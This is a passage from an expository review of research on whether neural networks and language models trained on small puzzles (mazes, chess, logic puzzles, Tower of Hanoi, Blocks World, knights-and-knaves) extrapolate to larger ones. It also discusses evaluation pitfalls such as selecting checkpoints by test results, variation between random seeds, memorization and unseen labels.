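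Esteves and colleagues also redrew the mazes with walls and passages one pixel wide and trained new networks on the 9×9 versions. The puzzles had not changed, but the average at 59×59 fell to 43 percent with progressive training and 47 percent without it. Their own network, NeuralSolver, averaged 99.97 percent on the redrawn mazes and 100 percent on the originals, with about 53,000 weights instead of 784,000. It also uses recall, but replaces the block with a single layer whose learned gates control which features it keeps and which it overwrites. Part of the earlier networks' trouble therefore came from their design and the way the mazes were drawn.

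*Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the remaining errors at 201×201 are avoidable. It reports 100 percent accuracy at 13×13, 59×59 and 201×201 from a network with about 10,000 weights. At each step, a random selection of squares update their numbers using those of their immediate neighbours. The largest mazes took 13,000 steps. Training resembles progressive training because it often resumes from states that the network reached earlier, sometimes after deliberate damage. The design gives the network some help by preventing information from passing through walls, a rule that the earlier networks had to learn.

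### Loops and open starts

The maze networks appear to have learned a method that works at many sizes, and Knutson and colleagues tried to identify it. They compared the network of Bansal and colleagues with dead-end filling, a simple procedure that fills in every cell with only one open neighbour, except the two ends of the route, and repeats until none are left. In a maze without loops, only the route remains. Each pass shortens every dead end by one cell, so a maze with longer dead ends needs more passes, just as the network needs more iterations on larger mazes.

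Dead-end filling fails when a maze has loops, because each cell on a loop has at least two open neighbours and the procedure never fills it. The network failed in the same way and left loops in its answers. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its output matched dead-end filling's 98.8 percent of the time, including when both were wrong. Running the network for more than 30 iterations did not help with loops.

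The network stops matching dead-end filling when the start has several open neighbours. Dead-end filling still solves such mazes correctly, but the network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent. The more open neighbours the start had, the lower the accuracy was. For a different type of network, which updates its features until they stop changing, accuracy fell only to 94 percent. For both networks, the share of failures stayed roughly constant as the mazes grew. In the original experiments, every test maze started at a dead end, so testing on larger mazes could not have revealed this problem.

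Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with some loops, which they created by removing each remaining wall between neighbouring cells with a small probability. A 9×9 maze has 16 such walls, so a probability of 1 percent gives about one maze in seven a loop. Even this small change greatly improved accuracy across all the test mazes. However, the new networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes, and their answers no longer matched any procedure the researchers could identify.

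Some of that decline may come from loops, which are more common in the larger test mazes. With the same 1 percent chance of removing each remaining wall, a 59×59 maze loses about eight of 841 and almost always has a loop. This makes the effects of loops and size harder to separate, except in the loop-free tests.

The same study casts doubt on one explanation for why these networks extrapolate. Bansal and colleagues suggested that their networks settle into a fixed state once they have solved a maze. Knutson and colleagues found that these networks' features usually kept alternating between two states while the answer stayed correct. The other type of network always settled into a fixed state, but it made more mistakes on mazes larger than 59×59. Reaching a fixed state is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for extrapolation.

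### Chess and Sudoku by difficulty

Chess puzzles test whether extra iterations help when the problem gets harder but not larger. Bansal and colleagues sorted puzzles by rating and trained networks to predict the best next move on the 600,000 easiest. On held-out puzzles of the same difficulty, recurrent networks with recall and progressive training were right 94 percent of the time. On the next 100,000 puzzles, they scored 82.7 percent, compared with 78.8 percent for the original recurrent design and 61.2 percent for feed-forward networks.

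The researchers also tested the networks on even harder chess puzzles, ranked from 700,000 to 800,000 and from 1 million to 1.1 million. Recall and progressive training still helped, but accuracy seemed to reach a ceiling that neither could raise. The averages exclude about half of the chess networks because they failed to reach 99 percent training accuracy.

Extra iterations helped much less with chess than with mazes. The best chess networks, trained with 30 iterations, peaked at iteration 57, while the best maze networks peaked at iteration 984 on 59×59 mazes. One likely reason is that information can cross an 8×8 board in two iterations. Any further benefit would have to come from something like looking more moves ahead, and there is little sign of that in these results.

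The chess and maze scores are also hard to compare because a chess answer is only one move. Esteves and colleagues changed the maze task so that the network outputs only the next step from a random position. Feed-forward networks, which had solved no complete 59×59 maze, chose the right step 72 percent of the time on mazes far larger than those in training, while random guessing scored 30 percent. A network can probably get many single steps right using only the nearby walls. In another task, an agent had to fetch a key and open a door. Bansal and colleagues' design, adapted to output a single action, chose correctly 97 percent of the time on 128×128 images, but it earned only a quarter of the possible reward when it had to complete the task.

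Sudoku has a similar difficulty split, and extra computing helped much more there than in chess. Etcheverry and colleagues' network solved 66.1 percent of boards harder than those in training with a single run per board. Because its updates are partly random, repeated runs can give different answers. With 2,048 runs per board, and the answer taken from the run with the highest confidence, it solved 98.5 percent.

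### Logic puzzles and lucky seeds

The maze and chess networks learned from examples with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead tries moves and receives rewards. In *PUZZLES*, Estermann, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2024) built a reinforcement learning benchmark from 40 logic puzzles collected by the programmer Simon Tatham. Most of the puzzles can be made larger or smaller.

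The researchers used three of these puzzles for their size split. In Netslide, the player slides rows and columns of tiles to connect a network of pipes. In Same Game, the player clears a board by removing groups of squares of one colour. In Untangle, the player moves points until none of the lines between them cross. The agents used a Transformer and received a reward only for finishing a puzzle within 10,000 steps.

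| Puzzle | Training size | Larger size | Solved at training size | Solved at larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netslide | 2×3 | 3×3 | 100% | 18.6% |
| Same Game | 2×3 | 5×5 | 99.8% | 9.4% |
| Untangle | 4 points | 6 points | 99.8% | 87.3% |

An agent moving at random for 10,000 steps sometimes solves a puzzle by accident, so these percentages should be compared with those for random play. The researchers selected these puzzles because random play solved at least 10 percent of them, so the Same Game agents appear to have done no better than chance at 5×5. The Untangle agents did much better, but they took 3,340 steps on average to solve six-point puzzles that need at most 150, so they were evidently still relying on a lot of trial and error.

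Netslide results also varied widely between seeds. The best agent solved 23.3 percent of the 3×3 puzzles, while the worst solved 11.2 percent, about the same as random play. A researcher who trained only one agent could have found some extrapolation or none, depending on the seed.

Seeds can matter this much even when the size doesn't change. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) tested Transformers that apply one block repeatedly, on the same kind of bit-string task and at the training difficulty. One version averaged 100, 88 and 29 percent at three different learning rates, with standard deviations of 0, 31 and 47 points. An average of 29 with a standard deviation of 47 means that most runs scored either near 100 percent or near 0. When results split this way, the number of successful runs is more informative than the average.

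A low score at a larger size does not always mean that an agent failed to extrapolate. When Estermann and colleagues used the same learning algorithm to train ordinary agents directly on 3×3 Netslide, the agents solved only 9.2 percent of the puzzles, fewer than agents trained on 2×3 boards, so the 3×3 puzzle was hard to learn even with direct training. In Same Game, the change in size was an obstacle, since agents trained directly on the larger board solved 30.5 percent, about three times as many as those trained on the smaller one.

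### Choosing a checkpoint with the test

Researchers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training and later pick one to evaluate. The figures in the table above come from the checkpoints that did best at the training size. Estermann and colleagues also reported results for the checkpoints that did best at the larger size. With those, the share of larger puzzles solved rose from 9.4 to 18.1 percent in Same Game and from 87.3 to 93.7 percent in Untangle, but fell from 18.6 to 18.0 percent in Netslide.

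The researchers suggest that an agent may learn a more general strategy partway through training and then lose it as it adapts further to small puzzles. The step counts fit this explanation. In Same Game, the checkpoints chosen for larger boards were less specialized for the training size, taking 26 steps on average to solve a small board, compared with 9 for the others.

The higher scores are misleading as a measure of extrapolation, though, because choosing a checkpoint by its results on larger puzzles leaks information from the test into training. The agent's weights still come only from small puzzles, but someone who had only small puzzles could not have chosen the checkpoint this way.

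If a researcher uses the same puzzles to select a checkpoint and to test it, luck raises the score further. Suppose the researcher saves 20 checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 50 percent, and tests them all on the same 50 puzzles. Each score will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. If these errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 63 percent.

When choosing checkpoints, Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by using held-out examples of the training size. Another option is to choose checkpoints using puzzles of an intermediate size and report results only for larger sizes. This still uses some information about puzzles larger than those in training, but none from the final test sizes.

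### Six puzzles at up to 16 times the size

Grillo, Toccaceli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpolation*, designed a more careful size split with puzzles from the same collection. They chose six puzzles whose larger versions introduce few new elements and in which a player can always recover from a mistake. The first requirement excludes Sudoku, because a larger grid needs new digits, and a network might fail on those even if it had learned the rules.

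For each puzzle, the training size is the smallest one with at least 40,000 different instances. In early experiments with smaller boards, the networks overfitted to the few available instances and did not generalize at all, while much larger boards made training slow. The standard Tower of Hanoi has only six instances per size, so it cannot meet the 40,000-instance minimum at any size.

The researchers then tested each network on six sets of 50 puzzles. One set uses the training size, two use the next two sizes up, and the other three have about 4, 9 and 16 times as many cells as the training puzzles. For Net, where the training boards are 4×4, the larger boards are 5×5, 6×6, 8×8, 12×12 and 16×16.

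Their main network represents a puzzle as a graph, much as NeuroSAT does with a formula. Each cell is a node, and in some puzzles extra nodes hold shared information, such as the number of tents required in a row. Nodes exchange messages with their neighbours three times, then all the cells choose their actions at once. The network repeats this on the updated board until it solves the puzzle or runs out of steps. In training, it earns a reward whenever more cells match the solution than at any earlier step. When the researchers rewarded only finished puzzles, the networks learned almost nothing.

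The table gives the average results of three graph networks per puzzle, at the training size.

| Puzzle | Task | Training size | Different puzzles found | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tents | Place a tent beside each tree, with no tents touching | 5×5 | 85,118 | 99.7% |
| Light Up | Light every square without one bulb lighting another | 5×5 | 412,624 | 99.3% |
| Mosaic | Colour squares to match counts of black squares nearby | 4×4 | 872 | 100% |
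| Loopy | Draw a single closed loop that fits the number clues | 4×4 | 85,785 | 68.8% |
| Net | Rotate tiles to connect a network | 4×4 | 42,029 | 99.8% |
| Unruly | Balance black and white, with no three in a row alike | 6×6 | 41,222 | 83.7% |

The researchers trained on 4×4 Mosaic boards, although their own rule would have required 5×5. They found only 872 different puzzles at 4×4, compared with 192,533 at 5×5. Training could cover nearly all of the 872, so the network's perfect score on 4×4 boards may partly reflect memorization. Results also varied with the random seed for some puzzles. The standard deviation between networks was 19 points in Unruly, compared with a quarter of a point in Net.

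Estermann and colleagues' agents had generally done worse on these puzzles, even on smaller boards. The best of them solved 45 percent of 4×4 Tents puzzles, 29 percent of 3×3 Mosaic puzzles and no Loopy or Unruly puzzles. However, those agents moved a cursor around the board and changed one cell at a time, so the two approaches differ in more than the use of a graph.

Grillo and colleagues report results for the larger boards only as an average over all six puzzles, after dropping the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. Dropping these scores makes the average less sensitive to one unusual run, but it can hide a puzzle on which the networks extrapolate perfectly or always fail. The published results therefore cannot show which of the six puzzles the networks learned to solve at any size.

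In the pooled results, the graph networks did much better than Transformers given the same nodes, both at the training size and on larger boards. The Transformers received each node's position on the board instead of its links to other nodes, so larger boards gave them unfamiliar positions. In the graph networks, each node still had the same kind of neighbourhood. The result supports using graphs for these puzzles, but it does not show that Transformers cannot learn the rules.

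The researchers also compared graph networks with and without a memory that carries information from one step to the next. Memory helped at the training size and on slightly larger boards. On much larger boards, the networks without memory did better and solved a few puzzles with 16 times as many cells. This may be a form of overthinking, since larger puzzles take more steps and errors in the memory have more time to build up. A network without memory avoids this because it starts from the current board at every step. Both versions see the board at every step, so if this explanation is right, recall alone did not prevent the problem.

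Grillo and colleagues chose their checkpoints by performance on puzzles one size larger than those in training. The first of their larger test sets uses that same size, so its scores have the same problem as the selected scores in *PUZZLES*. The tests at 4, 9 and 16 times the training size are better evidence of extrapolation, although the choice of checkpoint still favoured networks that performed well one size above training.

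## Small models trained on Tower of Hanoi and similar puzzles

Although the standard Tower of Hanoi has only six instances per size, some researchers have trained small models on it. They generated all the puzzles themselves, so they know which sizes the models saw. Across three such studies, results range from failing at two disks to solving 20 disks without an error, in over a million moves. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers built the training data.

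### Predicting one step at a time

For the RecurrReason benchmark, Mannem and colleagues trained two fairly small Transformers, T5-small (60 million weights) and GPT-2 (124 million), on the Tower of Hanoi, checker jumping, Blocks World and river crossing. They compared versions of each model pre-trained on web text with copies trained from scratch on puzzles alone.

The models learn to predict the next state on a shortest solution to a puzzle, given the current state and the goal as text. In a test, the model receives the starting state and then continues from its own outputs. An attempt fails if the model breaks a rule, writes something unreadable, returns to an earlier state, stops too soon, or takes more than twice as many steps as necessary.

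The researchers held out a fifth of the instances with N from 1 to 7 to test the models on puzzles of the same sizes as in training, and used instances with N from 8 to 10 to test them on larger puzzles. The table shows the pre-trained T5's results after training on each puzzle.

| Puzzle | Instances with N = 1 to 7 | Solved, unseen small puzzles | Solved, N = 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 549 | 97.27% | 81.00% |
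| Tower of Hanoi | 42 | 11.11% | 0% |
| Checker jumping | 2,700 | 1.11% | 0.10% |
| River crossing | 630 | 0% | 0% |

In Blocks World, T5 solved 84 percent of the puzzles at both eight and nine blocks and 75 percent at ten. This shows extrapolation to more blocks but not to longer solutions, because solutions in this benchmark do not get noticeably longer beyond seven blocks.

T5's Hanoi score of 11.11 percent comes from solving one puzzle out of nine, which had one disk and took one move. T5 failed every held-out puzzle with two or more disks. Its score of zero on 8 to 10 disks is therefore little evidence about extrapolation, since it had no working method for small puzzles that could have carried over to larger ones. The checker-jumping scores are even less informative, because T5 solved only puzzles that started in the goal position.

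GPT-2 shows a clearer failure to extrapolate. It solved 24.55 percent of the unseen small Blocks World puzzles and none of the larger ones. About 81 percent of its failures on small puzzles were loops of legal moves, while 91 percent of those on larger puzzles were illegal moves.

Mannem and colleagues blame GPT-2's design. GPT-2 processes its input from left to right, and the state comes before the goal, so its representation of the state cannot depend on the goal. T5's encoder can relate every part of the input to every other part. This explanation is plausible, and putting the goal first would be an easy way to test it. The two models also differ in their pre-training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the design.

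### Why T5 learned only Blocks World

Mannem and colleagues give three reasons why T5 succeeded at Blocks World and not at the other puzzles, but none of them fits all the results. In Blocks World, checking a move requires looking only at the tops of two stacks, solutions get longer only slowly as blocks are added, and the puzzles provide many examples of the same kind of move.

Having to find the top piece when checking moves doesn't make the Tower of Hanoi harder than Blocks World, because both puzzles require it. The researchers count Hanoi as harder because a model has to scan the list of disks on a peg to find the top one, but their format lists the disks from top to bottom, so the top disk always comes first. The puzzles differ more in how a solver chooses among legal moves. In Hanoi, the right first move depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even, which a model can't tell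 from the top disks alone.

River crossing fits this argument better because its safety rule concerns everyone on a bank. But T5 also failed the held-out puzzles with one actor and one agent, who can't break the safety rule and only need to get into the boat together. A problem with the data format or the training, rather than the difficulty of the rule, may have caused such a complete failure.

Solution length explains even less, because the small puzzles are too short for accumulated errors to be the main reason for the failures. The small river-crossing puzzles average only 3.5 moves, since many of them start with some pairs already across. A model that got half of its moves wrong should still solve at least 9 percent of them, or about 11 of the 126 held-out puzzles. T5 solved none. In Hanoi, the researchers' error formula predicts 86 percent success at two disks if the model gets one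 move in 20 wrong, and T5 failed there as well.

The number of examples does not explain the pattern either. Checker jumping had almost five times as many small puzzles as Blocks World, and usually only one to three legal moves at each step, but T5 learned nothing useful from them. When the researchers trained T5 from scratch on the same Blocks World puzzles, it scored 0 percent, so the pre-trained model's success depended on pre-training as well as on the structure of the puzzle.

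### The shortage of distinct Hanoi puzzles

A shortage of data is still a serious problem for Hanoi in particular. Mannem and colleagues held out nine of the 42 small puzzles, which left 33 for training. Each long solution provides many steps to learn from, and the 42 puzzles have 1,482 moves in total. But all the puzzles of a given size repeat one pattern of moves, and the six puzzles with seven disks account for more than half of the total.

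Shortest solutions also cover only a small part of the puzzle's legal arrangements. Seven disks have 2,187 legal arrangements on three pegs. The six shortest solutions for moving the full stack from one peg to another pass through only 381 of them, partly because each solution visits the same arrangements as its reverse. A model that makes one wrong but legal move can easily end up in an arrangement that never occurred in its training data, with no example of how to recover.

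One way to make more puzzles is to change the labels on the disks. *A model of errors in transformers* uses prompts that shuffle the labels of ten disks, which allows up to 3.6 million versions of the same puzzle. Malach and colleagues use random disk sizes, which allow about 186 billion sets of eight disks. A model can't memorize the labelled moves for so many sets. However, the underlying sequence of moves is the same for every set of eight, so relabeling doesn't make the solutions more varied.

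### Step-by-step traces and a memory tool

Malach and colleagues mainly studied state space models, which read text one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. A standard Transformer can look back at every earlier token, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. A fixed memory reduces that computation but limits what a model can do. The researchers prove that a model with a fixed memory must eventually fail on any task whose number of likely answers keeps growing as the task gets larger. For example, a memory with only a million possible states cannot keep track of which of two million answers is correct.

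An external memory removes this limit. The researchers gave each model a tool that stores the puzzle and everything the model writes while solving it, except the commands to the tool and the tool's replies. The model can move one or more pointers through this text, one token left or right at a time, and read the token at a pointer's position.

The training examples are traces, which record every command, note and answer needed to solve a puzzle by a fixed procedure. The Hanoi trace works as follows:

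1. The pointer moves along the starting peg, and the model writes B and C alternately, once per disk. This tells it whether the number of disks is odd or even, which determines the first move.
2. The model writes the next move. On every other turn it moves the smallest disk, and on the turns between it makes the only legal move with another disk.
3. The pointer passes over the old position one disk at a time while the model writes out the new position, in which one disk has moved.
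4. The model returns to step 2, until all the disks are on the target peg.

The model rewrites the position after each move, so a nine-disk solution takes over 42,000 tokens and a 12-disk solution over 385,000. A solution counts as correct only if every token is right.

The researchers trained five kinds of network from scratch on puzzles with up to eight disks. All of them solved every eight-disk test puzzle, which shows that they had learned to carry out the procedure at that size. The best Mamba network, a type of state space model, also solved 49 percent of 12-disk puzzles, which have solutions about 16 times as long. The other four kinds got no further than eight disks. They were two Transformers and two older recurrent networks, an LSTM and a similar design called a GRU.

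The same tool gave much stronger results on addition. Mamba and the LSTM trained on numbers with up to five digits, then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Their trace follows the method taught in school. Two pointers start at the last digits of the two numbers. The model reads a digit from each, writes the sum and the carry, and moves both pointers left. At the end, it copies out the digits in the correct order.

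This trace extrapolates because a longer sum has more steps but no new kinds of step. Two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 have only 200 combinations, and five-digit sums can cover all of them. Malach and colleagues prove more generally that, in principle, a simple learning algorithm with a fixed memory and an interactive tool can extrapolate on any computable task of this kind if its training traces cover nearly all the combinations of internal state and symbol that it will need later. The proof concerns an algorithm that matches strings against its training data, so it doesn't guarantee that an ordinary neural network will do the same.

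The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered for addition. When Mamba had to write the answer directly, it was perfect on five-digit sums but extrapolated little or not at all. The same happened when it could make a single call to a calculator, probably because it still had to copy two long numbers into the command from its fixed-size memory. When it had to predict the tool's replies instead of receiving them, it did poorly even at the training sizes.

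These experiments test whether a network can keep following a procedure on larger puzzles, but not whether it can discover the procedure, since the traces already contain it. T5's task was harder in this respect because its training data showed the correct states without any intermediate working.

### Differences between seeds and between traces

Mamba's 49 percent comes from the best of ten seeds. Malach and colleagues report that Mamba always got at least 99.75 percent of tokens right for 12 disks, but the share of puzzles it solved varied with the seed. This is possible because the traces are so long. A network with 99.75 percent of its tokens right would still make about 960 errors in a 12-disk trace. To solve half of these puzzles without a mistake, a network can make only about one error per 540,000 tokens, if errors are independent. Networks from different seeds can therefore have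 nearly the same share of correct tokens, yet differ in whether they solve any 12-disk puzzles.

The best seed's result shows that a network of this type can extrapolate to 12 disks, but not how well a typical one does. Choosing a seed by its results on larger puzzles also raises the score, just as choosing a checkpoint that way does. The comparison between networks is uneven too, because the researchers tried ten seeds for Mamba and for Pythia, one of the Transformers, but only three for each of the others. If one LSTM in five extrapolated, for example, there would be about a 50% chance that none of the three trained LSTMs would.

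Pythia's failure is more convincing because it was trained with as many random seeds as Mamba. None of its runs got more than 93 percent of the tokens right on larger puzzles.

The ranking of the networks also depends on the trace. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the networks on puzzles with up to seven disks, using a trace based on the recursive solution. The model writes the solution for one disk, then builds each larger solution from two copies of the previous one. It swaps different pegs in each copy and moves the largest disk between the two copies. The table shows the largest puzzles each network solved more than 5 percent of the time.

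| Network | Turn-by-turn trace, trained on up to 8 disks | Recursive trace, trained on up to 7 disks |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 12 disks (49%) | 8 disks (100%) |
| LSTM | 8 disks (100%) | 9 disks (83%) |
| GRU | 8 disks (100%) | 8 disks (100%) |
| Pythia (Transformer) | 8 disks (100%) | 7 disks (100%) |
| Mistral-style Transformer | 8 disks (100%) | 8 disks (87%) |

With the recursive trace, the LSTM extrapolated furthest, and one of the Transformers solved puzzles with one more disk than it saw in training. Both traces describe methods that work for any number of disks, so the differences come from how easily each network can learn and repeat the steps. These results don't support the broad conclusion that state space models extrapolate on Hanoi and Transformers do not.

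### One instruction at a time

*Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) also uses an external memory, but its model receives only one instruction from the memory at a time. Futuhi and Sturtevant call this design Chain of Computation. For Hanoi, the model is a Transformer with 10.8 million weights, trained from scratch and run in a loop.

For a puzzle with three disks, the loop begins with a single instruction to move all three from peg 1 to peg 3. The network then writes three simpler instructions: move two disks from peg 1 to peg 2, move disk 3 to peg 3, and move the two disks from peg 2 to peg 3. An instruction that concerns only one disk produces an actual move. The network also writes the number of the instruction to process next, and the loop ends when that number is −1. The puzzle takes ten passes through the loop and produces seven moves.

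This keeps the input short no matter how long the solution gets. A standard language model would have to find the relevant instruction among everything it had written so far. Futuhi and Sturtevant prove, for a greatly simplified Transformer, that the risk of error at each step rises as irrelevant text accumulates but stays constant if the model is given only the relevant text.

Their main Hanoi experiment used puzzles with 1 to 15 disks for both training and testing. They held out a random share of the instructions from these puzzles, trained the network on the rest, and then tested it on complete puzzles. It solved 92 percent of the puzzles on average when they held out 5 percent of the instructions, 70 percent when they held out 35 percent, and 41 percent when they held out half. These scores measure how well the network fills in missing steps at sizes it was trained on. The researchers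 describe the 70 percent as substantially better than earlier methods, including that of Malach and colleagues, but the figures are not comparable because Mamba was tested on 12-disk puzzles, which were larger than any in its training data.

Most of the errors came from numbers that the network had not seen in training. Every instruction has its own number, and a 15-disk puzzle uses more than 49,000 instructions. When given an unfamiliar disk or instruction number, the network often miscalculated the next instruction's number and jumped to the wrong place. Futuhi and Sturtevant replaced the numbers used in this calculation with placeholders and let ordinary code do the arithmetic. The network then solved every puzzle, and the amount of training data it needed grew only in proportion to the number of disks.

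Another version uses no numbering. It keeps the instructions in a stack and always processes the top one. This version solved every puzzle from 1 to 20 disks, the largest of which takes 1,048,575 moves. Its training data also came from puzzles with 1 to 20 disks, with 15 percent of the instructions held out, so the result does not show extrapolation from 15 disks to 20.

The result is less surprising given how few different instructions there are. Without the numbering, all the puzzles from 1 to 20 disks use only 216 distinct instructions. The network saw about 184 of these in training, correctly worked out the other 32 or so, and made no mistakes in over a million moves. This is strong evidence of reliable execution, but it doesn't show how the network would do on sizes beyond the training range. The maze experiment has the same limit, since the researchers tested on new mazes of the three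 sizes used in training.

### Labels that never appear in training

A 21-disk puzzle would begin with an instruction to move 21 disks, but the number 21 does not occur in the training data for the 20-disk network. A network trained from scratch cannot learn from that data that 21 follows 20, so the unfamiliar symbol can make it fail on larger puzzles even if it would otherwise carry out the right steps.

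For Blocks World, Futuhi and Sturtevant labeled the blocks B1, B2 and so on, and trained a network on 500 puzzles at each size from 5 to 40 blocks. The network solved all 50 new test puzzles at each of these sizes but did not generalize to larger ones. They attribute this to the network never having learned what the new labels meant. The network also failed when they replaced a block's label with an unseen one, so an unfamiliar label is enough to cause failure even without extra blocks. Larger puzzles may cause other difficulties too, such as unfamiliar input positions.

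Labels that are rare in training may cause similar trouble. With ten training puzzles per size, the network solved 86 percent of test puzzles with 38 blocks, none with 39 and 2 percent with 40. The label B40 appears only in the ten training puzzles with 40 blocks, and B39 only in those with 39 or 40, so the network saw few examples of either. Rarity probably isn't the whole explanation, because in a version of the task with several starting stacks, the score fell only from 58 percent at 38 blocks to 40 percent at 40.

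Unseen labels may also be a problem in RecurrReason. Mannem and colleagues number the disks from 1 to N, so disks 8, 9 and 10 never appear in the small Hanoi puzzles. They label blocks with letters, and the larger puzzles presumably use some letters that the smaller ones don't. Pre-training may have helped T5 with new labels, since the text it was pre-trained on contained the whole alphabet. Pre-training must have helped in other ways too, because without it T5 failed even on small puzzles, whose labels had appeared in training.

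Researchers can avoid introducing new symbols in larger puzzles by drawing the labels for every size from the same pool. Malach and colleagues labeled disks with numbers from 1 to 100, so a network can learn the order of the numbers from small sets of disks and then see no new symbols in a 12-disk puzzle. Pan and colleagues did the same with the variable names in their satisfiability formulas.

A common pool would not work as easily for Sudoku, where larger grids need new digits. Another solution is to build a network that treats all symbols alike, so that swapping two symbols in the puzzle is guaranteed to swap them in the answer and change nothing else. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* describes such a network. After training only on 9×9 Sudoku, the network generalized to 16×16 and 25×25 grids. Earlier networks of the same family could not extrapolate to those sizes.

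A low score on larger puzzles is good evidence that a model fails to extrapolate only if the model does well on unseen puzzles of the training sizes, and its training data includes enough distinct small puzzles and all the labels used in the larger ones. A Hanoi experiment could meet the last two conditions by drawing disk labels from a fixed pool and letting puzzles start and end in any legal arrangement. Seven disks would then have nearly 4.8 million pairs of different starting and target positions, even with the labels fixed, and the solutions would differ in more than peg names.

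## Language models trained on small logic puzzles

Small models trained on the Tower of Hanoi had few distinct puzzles to learn from, and larger Blocks World puzzles contained labels that were absent from the models' training data. Knights-and-knaves puzzles largely avoid both problems. Everyone on an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say. A puzzle's size, N, is the number of people. Puzzles of every size draw names from the same list, and those names appear in a language model's pre-training data, so a larger puzzle has more statements but no unfamiliar symbols.

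### A puzzle with two people

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two people, Oliver and Jacob. Oliver says that he is a knight and that Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight, which means that they are the same kind.

Suppose Oliver is a knave. If Jacob is a knight, the two are different kinds, so Jacob's claim is false, which is impossible for a knight. If Jacob is a knave, they are the same kind, so his claim is true, which is impossible for a knave. Oliver must therefore be a knight, so what he says is true and Jacob is a knave.

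Each puzzle is a small satisfiability problem. Each person has a variable that is true if the person is a knight. In a solution, each variable has the same truth value as that person's statement. N people have 2^N possible assignments. The generator's solver tries them all, and the generator keeps only puzzles with exactly one solution. Random guessing therefore solves 25 percent of two-person puzzles, 12.5 percent of three-person puzzles and 0.4 percent of eight-person puzzles.

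### Fine-tuning at one size

Xie and colleagues first tested 11 language models without extra training. None scored above 70 percent on puzzles with two people or above 11 percent on puzzles with eight.

They then fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, that is, trained them further on a small, specialized dataset. Each fine-tuned copy was trained on puzzles of only one size, from two to eight people. There were 1,000 training puzzles per size, except for two people, where the limited number of combinations allowed only 200. Some copies were trained on puzzles with only the final answer, and others on puzzles with a worked solution. The limits on the complexity of statements were the same at every size.

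A model can score well on its training puzzles by memorizing the answers. To test for this, the researchers made small changes to the puzzles. For example, if one word is changed so that Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knight, the answer changes, and both people are now knights. A model that had only memorized the original answer would get this version wrong.

The researchers combined two quantities into a memorization score:

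score = accuracy × (1 − consistency).

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. The score is accuracy multiplied by one minus consistency, which equals the share of all puzzles that the model solved only in their original form. For example, a model that solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, but only 40 of those 90 after the change, scores 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5. The fine-tuned models scored about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles and lower on smaller ones.

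An unreliable model can get a positive score without memorizing anything, because it may solve one puzzle and fail a similar one by chance. If it solves each puzzle independently with probability p, its expected score is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A score of 0.5 is too high to explain this way. But Xie and colleagues also see signs of memorization in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored above 0.3 on three-person test puzzles. With 100 puzzles, such a score has a margin of error of several hundredths, so it is much weaker evidence of memorization than a score of 0.5.

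Changing people's names or the order of their statements generally reduced accuracy less than changing the logic. One exception was a version in which knights lie and knaves tell the truth, where accuracy fell almost to zero. Because this change doesn't make the puzzle larger, a size split would not have revealed that the models relied on the usual meaning of "knight".

Despite the memorization, models fine-tuned on puzzles of one size generally improved on smaller and larger ones too. The largest experiment tested transfer from large puzzles to small ones, the reverse of a size split. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved about 90 percent of new puzzles with four or five people. The copy trained on answers alone solved 52 percent of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none before training.

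Training on large puzzles did not always help with small ones. The copy of GPT-4o-mini trained on worked solutions to eight-person puzzles did poorly on two-person puzzles because it sometimes got stuck in a loop. In one example, it correctly assumed that both people were knights and found no contradiction, but then kept repeating that there was none instead of giving the answer. All of its training solutions covered eight people, so it had probably not learned to stop after two.

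Some of the improvement at other sizes may come from learning how to present an answer. Before fine-tuning, Llama3-8B solved almost no three-person puzzles, although random guessing would solve one in eight, so it was probably often failing to give a complete answer in the required form. Even training on answers that each had at least one person wrong raised its scores. However, after training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with correct answers, it solved 87 percent of three-person puzzles, far too many for learning the answer format to be the whole explanation.

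The researchers also looked for signs of reasoning inside copies of Llama3-8B trained on answers alone. They used a simple classifier to tell true conclusions about a puzzle from false ones, based on the numbers inside each layer. The classifier was almost perfect in the middle layers, but it reached 85 percent accuracy in later layers when puzzles had more people. This suggests that a model that answers immediately could run out of layers on larger puzzles, since it has a fixed number of them. Writing out the reasoning gives a model more computation, much as extra iterations did for the maze networks.

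### Training on up to seven people and testing on eight

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), a different team despite the shared surname, used the same kind of puzzle in *Logic-RL*, training on small puzzles and testing on larger ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a model with about 7 billion weights, on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven people. The training data included no worked solutions. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and a program rewarded it for using the right format and identifying every person correctly.

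| People | In training | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 49% | 99% |
| 3 | yes | 40% | 99% |
| 4 | yes | 25% | 94% |
| 5 | yes | 11% | 92% |
| 6 | yes | 6% | 91% |
| 7 | yes | 2% | 80% |
| 8 | no | 1% | 67% |

The rise from 1 to 67 percent at eight people is clear evidence of extrapolation. (The paper lists this gain as 48 points, but its own scores give 66.)

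Accuracy was already falling within the training range, so the lower score at eight people does not by itself show that the model fails beyond that range. If the model identified each person correctly with the same probability, independently of the others, its score of 80 percent at seven people would predict about 77 percent at eight. The actual score was 10 points lower. But the same calculation, applied to the score at six people, predicts 90 percent at seven, and the actual score there was also 10 points lower.

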